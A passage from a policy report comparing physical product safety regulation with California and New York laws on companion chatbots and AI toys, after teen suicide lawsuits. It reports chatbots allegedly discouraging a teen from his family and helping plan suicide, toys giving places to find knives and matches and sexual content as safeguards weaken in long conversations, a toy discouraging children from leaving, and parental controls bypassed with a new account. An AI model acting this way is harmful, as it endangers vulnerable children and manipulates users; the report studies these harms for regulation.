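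The agency lost for three other reasons. First, it had counted 209 deaths and near misses from 2009 through 2021 but had not published the underlying reports for comment, even with personal details removed. In 123 of those cases, it didn't know whether the blind was stock or custom. Second, it estimated the cost of changing custom blinds from the prices of stock ones, which are cheaper. Third, it gave companies only 180 days to comply. At least 401 commenters had said this was too short, and the CPSC's own staff had recommended one or two years, but the agency relied on a single manufacturer that thought 180 days was enough. The court also noticed arithmetic mistakes, including a calculation that 54.4 percent of 134,867 shipments was zero.

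The WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* says the voluntary standard has greatly reduced incidents and that members have always treated it as mandatory. Compliance seems to have been high, but that is only the second part of the 1981 test. A standard that every company follows can still leave a dangerous loop within a child's reach. The industry's next revision, in force from June 2024, bans free-hanging cords on custom blinds but still allows looped cords held by tension devices. The Consumer Federation of America notes that a two-year-old died in July 2023, while the court had the rule on hold.

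The ruling still allows the CPSC to issue a better-prepared rule, and the agency could easily provide a longer deadline and correct prices. The disclosure requirement could be harder to meet, because staff must remove private details from hundreds of reports before publishing them. But it should also help people like Mays, who want to see those reports. The CPSC had already lost a case over weak data in 2016, when another appeals court struck down its first rule on small, powerful magnets, according to Justia's *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025).

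### The rules withdrawn in 2025

The CPSC withdrew four proposed rules in August 2025. The Federal Register (2025) gives the dates when the agency started work on them, and the National Consumers League lists the benefits the agency had expected.

| Proposal | Work began | Time until formal withdrawal | Expected benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table saws | October 2011 | 14 years | $1.28–2.32 billion a year |
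| Recreational off-highway vehicles: rollovers | October 2009 | 16 years | About $500 million a year after costs |
| Off-highway vehicles: debris coming through the floor or sides | May 2021 | 4 years | More than $121 million |
| Aerosol dusters | July 2024 | 1 year | $1.93 billion a year after costs |

CPSC said in its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) that several proposals had sat on its agenda for years and that Congress had told it not to finish some of them. It objected to rules that raise costs, restrict choice or reduce competition. The objection about competition probably refers mainly to table saws. The proposed rule would have required a saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimeters into a test probe representing a finger, and one company, SawStop, held key patents on the technology. SawStop had offered to give up an important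 patent if the rule took effect, which would have weakened the objection but not removed it.

In the same statement, the CPSC withdrew two procedural proposals, including one on disclosure under section 6(b), and told staff to start rescinding the 1950s refrigerator standard because nobody makes the models it addresses anymore. It also rescinded guidance that set a higher value of a statistical life for children. Economists use this value to count a prevented death as a benefit. The CPSC said the guidance inflated benefits and made rules easier to challenge in court, but without it, a future rule to protect children will show smaller benefits for the same number of lives saved.

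The National Consumers League's *CPSC Abandons Critical Safety Rulemakings, Leaving Consumers at Risk* accused the agency of "politics and cruelty" and asked Congress to require the standards by law. Its criticism of the agency's reasoning is more convincing than that accusation. Neither the statement nor the formal notice says that a voluntary standard adequately reduces any of these risks, which is the reason that would count under the 1981 test.

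Congress can bypass the CPSC by naming a standard in a law, as it did for toys. The CPSC has withdrawn a proposal on lithium-ion batteries in electric bikes and scooters. In April 2025 the House passed a bill that would make three voluntary battery standards mandatory without changes, according to Keller and Heckman's *CPSC Withdraws Lithium-Ion Battery Rulemaking*.

### What chatbot companies have done voluntarily

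Several chatbot companies introduced protections for teenagers in late 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts, and the parent can set quiet hours, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the company detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to estimate which users were under 18. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in November 2025. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it worked on a new version with parental controls.

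The CPSC probably couldn't apply the 1981 test to a chatbot app, but lawmakers can use its two questions to decide whether to leave safety to the companies. They would first need a finished standard that an outsider can read and check, whereas each of these companies wrote its own policy and can change it at any time without a ballot. California has made a few such protections binding, but most are still company policy.

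**Do the measures adequately reduce the risk?** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model responded as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for its predecessor. That is a real improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, and it scored the model's replies, not what happened to users. The following month, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory judged four leading chatbots unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots often handled short, explicit messages well but missed warning signs that built up over longer conversations. Companies have since replaced the models in both tests, so neither result is a good guide to chatbots at the end of 2026.

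Parental controls, like the device that fixes a blind cord to the wall, protect a child only if an adult sets them up and the child can't get around them. In October 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around ChatGPT's controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Estimating users' ages could partly solve this problem, since it doesn't depend on parents, but the software will sometimes misclassify a 15-year-old as an adult. Take-up may also be low. In January 2024, the head of Snap told the Senate that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's controls, while the app had around 20 million teenage users in the United States. Removing a feature for all teenagers, as Character.AI did, is closer to selling a blind without a cord, because it depends much less on parents.

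It is unclear whether firms would substantially comply with voluntary standards. The largest companies have adopted some protections, and they have reputational and legal reasons to comply. But their protections differ, so there is no common standard against which to measure compliance. A teenager who loses access to one companion chatbot can also move to a smaller app with fewer restrictions. Assessing compliance would require testing a broad sample of apps, including obscure ones, and weighting the results by how many teenagers use each.

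On this evidence, the companies' measures would fail the 1981 test. They may well have prevented some harm, but nobody has shown how much, and there is no shared standard to comply with.

### AI toys and the toy standard

AI toys must already meet F963, a mandatory standard for physical hazards. When Congress adopted it in 2008, it told the CPSC to re-examine risks such as magnets, toxic substances, cords and batteries, none of which involve what a toy says. There seems to be no finished industry standard for a toy's conversation.

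In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published tests of several AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland*. A teddy bear called Kumma, made by FoloToy, told testers where to find matches and how to light them, and discussed sexual topics in detail. As with the chatbots, the tested toys' safeguards tended to weaken in longer conversations. OpenAI, whose model the bear used, cut off FoloToy's access. FoloToy stopped selling the bear but put it back on sale later that month, after conducting its own safety review.

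FoloToy reacted within days, far faster than Fisher-Price did with its sleeper. But a crib maker would need an independent laboratory to confirm that a redesigned crib met a published standard, and FoloToy had no equivalent standard to meet for the bear's conversation.

ASTM could add a section on conversation to F963, its toy safety standard. The section could require, for instance, that a toy refuse to explain how to light a match even after an hour of talk, and set a test with a fixed number of attempts. The CPSIA has a procedure for bringing revisions of F963 into federal law, so the section might become mandatory without another act of Congress. The CPSC would first have to accept that the section improves toy safety and that the agency has authority over what toys say. The manufacturers on the ASTM committee would also have enough votes to block the section.

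## Chatbot deaths and the laws that followed

Companion chatbots reached teenagers without a mandatory safety standard or a legal duty to report injuries. California has since passed two laws on these chatbots, each after a campaign by the parents of a teenager who had died.

### Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*, including one that played his girlfriend. Over the following months he withdrew from people and quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with the chatbot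 and died by suicide at age 14.

This account comes from a complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). At that stage the court had to assume that her allegations were true, and no trial later tested them.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later began confiding in it. His parents allege that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death.

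### How the cases came to light

Matthew Raine searched his son's phone after the death, expecting to find an explanation in text messages or social media, but instead found the conversations with ChatGPT. Garcia learned some of what had happened only by suing. She told senators in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) that her lawyers had read messages Sewell sent in his last minutes, but that she had not been allowed to see them. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, had claimed them as trade secrets.

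Neither death appeared as a chatbot case in any hospital sample, coroner's file or complaint database. Even a therapist treating Sewell for the app's effects did not hear about it.

The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content while he was alive. If so, OpenAI had a far more detailed record of the danger than any outsider, but unlike the treadmill maker Johnson, it had no legal duty to report it.

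Another case took much longer to become public. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023, more than three months before Sewell. The public learned of a possible connection with the app about 22 months later, when her parents sued Character Technologies in September 2025. There may be earlier, undiscovered cases. For a case to surface, a parent has to get into the phone, see a connection and usually find a lawyer. Garcia is a lawyer herself, which probably helped bring Sewell's case to light.

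### Who gave warnings, and when

According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA, an early chatbot, in 2021 because of its safety and fairness policies. Google employees worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to the text. Two engineers who had wanted to release it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched its chatbot about a year later. Google rehired both in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

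In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. The next month, Belgian newspapers reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot on the app Chai. That September, OpenAI's chief technology officer said AI could become "extremely addictive". The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the remark in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), its analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law.

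Most of these warnings were vague. A worry that people will read too much into a chatbot's words is much less specific than a prediction that a teenager will die. The Italian order is the best example of a specific warning, because a regulator identified the group at risk and acted a year before Sewell's death. But the order applied only in Italy and only to another company's app. Foreign regulators had also objected to the Rock 'n Play sleeper years before the CPSC did.

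OpenAI had clearer warnings before Adam died. In August 2024 it reported that some testers had written to GPT-4o, the model Adam later used, as if they had formed a bond with it, using lines such as "This is our last day together". It called for further study. Garcia's lawsuit, filed two months later, made the possible link between chatbots and suicide widely known.

### From the lawsuits to SB 243

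Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. In early 2025, California State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 and held a press conference with Garcia to promote it. She also testified at several hearings, according to a press release from Padilla's office. The Raines sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, and Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam's death.

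In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC said it was using its 6(b) authority, which allows broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). This authority comes from the FTC's own statute and is unrelated to the secrecy rule in section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. The orders required the companies to answer questions but not to change their chatbots. The FTC issued them 18 months after Sewell's death and two weeks after the Raines' lawsuit.

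Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and referred to "truly horrific and tragic examples" of harm to young people, as CTV News reported. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots but not customer service bots, bots that are features of video games, or simple voice-controlled speakers. The Senate committee's analysis lists what operators must do:

- Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
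- Tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, disclose that the user is talking to AI, show a reminder to take a break at least every three hours by default, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Operators must also begin sending annual reports to the state in July 2027.

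SB 243 requires a protocol, but it sets no limit on how often the protocol may fail and does not require an independent test. Its extra protections for minors also depend on the operator knowing the user's age. Garcia's statement that a companion chatbot "will not be able to speak to a child" about suicide therefore overstates what the law does. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If that is true, he died despite receiving many referrals of the kind SB 243 now requires.

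*A Victory for Children*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, announced that a second bill, Adam's Law, had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. It goes further than SB 243, for example by requiring risk assessments before release. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, along with other laws on children and technology, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

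### How long the laws took

| Death | Law that followed | From death to signature | From death to first duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, February 28, 2024 | SB 243, signed October 13, 2025 | 19½ months | 22 months |
| Adam Raine, April 11, 2025 | Adam's Law, signed September 10, 2026 | 17 months | About 27 months |

The last figure uses the deadline of July 1, 2027, which the April 2026 version of the bill set for most of its duties.

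Regulating physical products took much longer. Among the hazards compared earlier, the shortest delays were about five years, for refrigerators and cribs, and the delay for button batteries was 45 years. SB 243 took about a third as long as the refrigerator act. Counting from Juliana Peralta's death instead of Sewell's adds less than four months. New York's narrower law on AI companions came even sooner, in May 2025, about 14 months after Sewell died.

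But the earlier delays mostly ended with an act of Congress or a federal rule, while the chatbot laws are state laws. California has often moved quickly, as it did on discarded refrigerators and plastic bags. Laws that require little of companies are also easier to pass quickly. California's bag law required only a printed warning, and much of SB 243 consists of notices.

The chat logs probably helped too, because Garcia and the Raines could show legislators what the chatbots had written. Fisher-Price could argue for years about why a baby had stopped breathing, because nobody had seen it happen. Legislators also had the example of social media, which many of them think they regulated too late. Padilla said Adam's Law would "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster". State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers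 Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose argues that many of the bills copy approaches that did not work for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Garcia's lawsuit raised this question because it relied partly on strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Character Technologies replied that its app was a service and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output.

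On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. Applying a distinction from earlier cases, she treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check or the programming of chatbots to stutter like nervous people, but not where they arose from ideas the chatbots expressed. Courts had generally refused to treat ideas as products, and had rejected claims that the content of a video game or a *Dungeons & Dragons* book was defective. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, because the claim concerned the app's design.

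This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Lyft's app. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a teenager who says nobody cares about them. The reply expresses an idea, but the chatbot may have produced it because the company trained it to be agreeable. Conway did not have to decide which category such a reply belongs in.

Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words produced by a language model should count. She also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided the company, since Google had supplied computing services tailored to the company's needs.

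According to Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the ruling extends to chatbots an approach that courts had already used for social media. The law professor Eric Goldman is more skeptical, and his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". His caution is reasonable, because Conway decided only whether the case could continue, and her ruling does not bind other courts.

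### Where the suits stand

A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before the case reached a jury. ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

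Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) and said it would shut the app down if it could not find a suitable buyer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and families who sue later may have to compete with its other creditors for the remaining money.

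The main test of product liability for chatbots is now in San Francisco, where the California Superior Court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026, including the Raines', according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them. Five of those eight are wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors. Coordination lets one court handle the preparation for trial, but it does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused anyone's death.

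In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Florida is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026), which covers a mother's lawsuit over her daughter's death. A state that sues over misleading safety claims may not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, which could make its case easier to win than a family's. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), published on September 30.

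### Did the chatbots cause the deaths?

The plaintiffs in San Francisco allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years and had broken its terms of use. In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the user planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about Adam if the company's software did flag hundreds of his messages.

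The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. One is whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide among teenagers in general, and the other is whether a chatbot made the difference for one particular teenager. A chat log is useful evidence on the second question because it can show that the chatbot encouraged a plan or tried to stop it, but it can't show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. Sewell's decline began after he started using Character.AI. That fits his mother's account, but it also fits the possibility that he was becoming ill and turned to the app for comfort.

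Studies of chatbots' replies give only indirect evidence. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. The chatbots generally separated the most dangerous questions from the safest ones but were inconsistent on those in between. The study did not involve anyone at risk, and companies have since replaced the models.

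*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but each person chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way around.

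The California committee's analysis also quotes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. The study found that flattering chatbots can make people less able to correct their own mistakes, and that users prefer them anyway. A chatbot could plausibly make a crisis worse this way, but the study was about how people treat one another, not about self-harm.

Counting cases will not settle the general question either. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published in November 2026. If 4,000 people in that age group die by suicide in a year, a round figure close to the actual number, about 800 of them would have asked a chatbot for such advice even if chatbots had no effect. The number would probably be higher, because people in distress are more likely to ask.

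Suppose chatbots raise the risk for those 800 by 10 percent. That would mean about 80 more deaths, or 2 percent of the total. A yearly count of 4,000 typically varies by about 63 (the square root of 4,000) through chance alone, so the increase could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. It would be just as easy to miss 80 fewer deaths if chatbots saved lives by persuading people to get help.

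In its dispute with Fisher-Price over the Rock 'n Play, the CPSC could hire a researcher to test how the sleeper's angle affected babies. But researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. They could instead compare equally distressed teenagers who then used different chatbots or none, but they would need conversation records from the operators, and Character Technologies would not let even Garcia read her son's last messages.

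## Rules for AI toys and chatbots that apply before anyone is hurt

AI toys are easier to study than chatbot deaths because anyone can buy a toy and test how it responds, for example by asking where to find knives. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that exposed problems with the Kumma bear in 2025, has tested AI toys two years in a row. California and New York have since passed laws that will stop shops from selling such toys for several years. California will also require chatbot companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new model. These laws are anticipatory for the products they cover, although supporters of the California laws partly based their case on deaths linked to chatbot apps.

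### What the toys told their testers

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys and tested three. Kumma was a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy. Curio's Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model Grok, was for ages 3 to 12. Miko 3, a $199 robot with a screen for a face, was for ages 5 to 10. The fourth, a small plastic robot, couldn't stay online long enough to test.

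The testers asked where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also brought up sex, drugs and violence, either at the start of a conversation or during conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. Grok and Miko 3 had an age setting, which the testers generally put at five.

The toys Grok, Miko 3 and Kumma all tended to avoid mature topics early in a conversation. Grok and Miko 3 also refused most questions about dangerous objects, though Miko 3 suggested looking for matches in a kitchen drawer. Kumma gave likely places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. In longer conversations, Grok kept refusing, but Kumma explained sexual practices in detail and introduced ones the testers hadn't mentioned. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, so its conversations had little chance to drift.

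The testers also tried to say goodbye. Miko 3 sometimes objected and told one researcher it would feel "very sad" if they left. When a researcher said they wanted to play with their friends, the toy started a nursery rhyme video. Grok sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead.

The testers were adults, and in one conversation the researcher pressed Kumma persistently. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask about sex in the same way, and that the toys sometimes gave different answers to the same question. They published examples without failure rates, so the tests show that Kumma could give these replies but not how often a child would hear them. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, 27 percent of the toys' replies were inappropriate for children. But that rate depends on what the testers chose to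 ask, and a child who mostly talks about dinosaurs would presumably hear far fewer such replies.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. The table combines its results for six of them with those from the year before. The 2026 results come from Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026).

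| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma (FoloToy) | Sexually explicit in long conversations; gave places to find knives and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Miko 3 (Miko) | Mostly deflected; sometimes discouraged the user from leaving | Objected less to goodbyes; owners could turn the chatbot off |
| Grok (Curio) | Mostly deflected; sometimes discouraged the user from leaving | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
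| Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) | Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit again; gave places to find bleach and knives |
| AI Panda (GoLabs) | – | Sexually explicit; listed ten places to look for knives |
| Kamomo (Ropet) | – | Took photos even in a mode that should have prevented it |

The safeguards of the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier. Kumma has since improved, which suggests that a company can fix much of this problem if it tries. Alilo had also promised a "rigorous and detailed" review in December 2025, and the only outsiders who seem to have checked the result were a consumer group with a small budget for buying toys.

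### Who took the toys off sale

OpenAI said it cut off FoloToy in November 2025 because the company had violated its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). OpenAI doesn't let children under 13 use its models directly, but it allows other companies to build them into toys for young children if those companies keep minors safe. It told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations, but in this case it seems to have acted only after PIRG published replies from FoloToy's bear.

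A year later, retailers began pulling AI toys. NBC News bought a plush cat called the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, advertised as offering "safe roleplay" for children as young as three, and found that it described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reported that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to pull it from their websites. Days later, Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys flagged in PIRG's new report.

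On November 23, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend all sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 of these toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted the toy for children as young as three but gave its age range as 16 to 18. Amazon first replied that it requires sellers to follow the law. By December 3 it had removed toys from eight brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, and was requiring brands to get approval before selling AI toys.

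Amazon took about ten days, much faster than any recall described so far. But it hasn't explained how it will approve toys, and it can reverse its decision. eBay had not done the same. The removals also treated very different toys alike. They covered both Alilo, which had failed two years in a row, and Miko, which says PIRG's 2026 report named it as having the most consistent safeguards.

### Why the toy standard did not catch the problem

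These toys could all have met F963, the mandatory toy standard, and still failed PIRG's tests. To test a bear under F963, a laboratory drops it, pulls at its eyes, measures any parts that come off and checks its materials for toxic substances. A few samples are enough because every bear from the same production run should behave much the same.

Kumma's conversation came over the internet from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the owner could switch to a different company's model on a web page. When the testers switched to one from the French company Mistral, the bear gave particularly detailed instructions for lighting a match. A laboratory could not have tested every possible conversation with every model. Federal law requires a new test after a material change, meaning one that could affect whether the toy meets the existing rules, but a new model wouldn't affect any part of the bear that F963 covers.

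The CPSC's staff had anticipated some of this in their 2021 report on AI in consumer products. They proposed that the agency ask four questions about a product:

1. Does it contain AI?
2. What can the AI do?
3. How does the AI affect the safety of the people who use the product?
4. When does the AI change after sale, and do those changes affect safety?

The first two questions are easy to answer for Kumma, which had a language model that could talk about almost anything. The fourth would have drawn attention to the switch between models, which ordinary toy tests don't cover. The third is the hardest, because the staff had no measure of how dangerous a conversation is. Telling a child how to light a match can lead to a burn, which the CPSC would recognize as an injury, but the agency's statute doesn't clearly cover the harm a robot may do by looking frightened when a child wants to leave.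 The framework also had no pass mark, and toymakers didn't have to answer any of its questions because the Commission had not accepted it.

### California's ban on AI toys

Governor Newsom signed SB 867 on September 10, 2026, the same day he signed Adam's Law. From January 1, 2027, nobody in California may make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, keep one in order to sell it, or offer one to a retailer. The ban ends automatically on January 1, 2031.

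The enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. The word "marketed" should cover a plush rabbit that a seller promotes for three-year-olds but lists for ages 16 to 18. Companies can still sell AI companions that they market to adults.

SB 867 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on whether the system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Both exempt customer service bots and similar business tools. They also exempt video game bots that stick to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses in users.

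Most of the toys PIRG tested would probably fall under the ban, but the maker of a toy like Miko 3 could argue that a toy with no memory can't sustain a relationship. Miko 3's website described it as "built to be your new best friend", yet in 2025 it immediately forgot a researcher's favorite color. A court might answer that children can feel attached to a robot that forgets, as they do to ordinary dolls. The ban's wording doesn't settle this question, or whether a toy "includes" a chatbot that runs on a parent's phone.

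The ban doesn't stop families from keeping toys they already own, but read literally, it prohibits them from selling one at a yard sale. Enforcement may be weak because SB 867 relies on private lawsuits, as SB 243 does. The bill sets no separate fine and assigns no agency to check shops.

New York chose a narrower ban with stronger penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on November 24, 2026, and it runs for five years from February 22, 2027. It covers toys for children aged 12 and under, according to Giella. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) reports that the state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for each violation. Hochul's office justified the ban by citing tests of chatbot toys by "a national consumer watchdog", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026).

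### Whether four years will produce a standard

Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 867 "to allow time for safety regulations to be developed", according to his office's *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*. But the bill doesn't require anyone to develop them. It names no agency and sets no deadline or budget. If nobody writes a standard by the end of 2030, companies can sell the same toys again under the same rules. Section 104 of the CPSIA, by contrast, gave the CPSC a list of products and a schedule.

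One of the main objections in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, is that the ban only postpones the problem, since legislators will still have to decide how to regulate the toys when it expires. The think tank also objected that the bill was too broad. The version it criticized covered products for children under 18, well above the age limits in existing toy standards, and it feared that the ban would extend to tutoring tools and learning platforms that use play.

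The legislature partly met the second objection. Padilla's first draft covered children aged 12 and under, the version that passed the Senate went up to 18, and the final one stops at 16, which is still higher than F963's limit of 14. The final law covers only physical products, so it doesn't ban tutoring apps, but it probably does ban a robot that teaches reading through games and remembers its pupil. That is a real loss if such robots work. Murray and colleagues, who are critical of AI toys, cite a study in which a chatbot improved elementary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language.

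Supporters replied that the toys had already proved unsafe. An analysis by the California State Assembly includes Padilla's argument that the technology linked to Sewell Setzer's death was now going into toys. It also gives examples of toys that gave sexual advice and helped testers find knives. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from a children's advocacy group, also begins with SB 243 and Setzer's death. Neither document relies on an injury caused by what a toy said. Legislators had accepted evidence about one product as a reason to restrict another, much as Congress extended child-resistant packaging from medicines to liquid nicotine.

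The comparison with Sewell's case is imperfect, because a toy for a five-year-old is a different product from a chatbot app on a teenager's phone. The tests are better evidence for a pause. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, also argues that the long-term effects will be unknown until the first children raised with the toys grow up. That may be right, but a four-year ban can't reveal those effects, and researchers in California will have fewer children to study while it lasts. The ban makes most sense as a way to stop the market from growing while someone writes a conversation test, so the Reason Foundation's first objection remains strong.

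### What Adam's Law requires before release

California did not ban companion chatbots for minors outside toys. In 2025 the legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on another bill the next year, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. Adam's Law requires companies to look for such risks and reduce them, which is a much easier requirement to meet.

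GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, under which most of the duties begin on July 1, 2027. They apply to operators that allow users under 18, so a company that bars children mainly has to determine users' ages and publish how it does so. An operator can also skip the age check if it gives every user the main protections meant for children.

**Risk assessment.** Before making a new or substantially modified chatbot available, the operator must assess and document the risks to children. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. The assessment must cover foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological harm, highly offensive invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. The operator must summarize the results and describe the methods. If it used only public benchmarks (standard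 sets of test questions), it must justify not doing other tests.

The law counts psychological harm only if it would be severe for "a reasonable child", but sets no such limit on physical harm, including self-harm. An operator might therefore give less weight to distress that affects only unusually vulnerable children, who are the ones a companion chatbot is most likely to hurt.

Adam's Law requires the operator to take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" each risk it finds, but it sets no maximum failure rate. The operator designs the test and decides what result is good enough, whereas a laboratory testing a crib can compare the gap between two slats with a legal limit.

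For children, memory of past conversations and push notifications must be off by default. Sessions are limited to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things, including expressing romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, flattering the child excessively and discouraging breaks. Miko 3's goodbyes in 2025 would have broken several of these rules.

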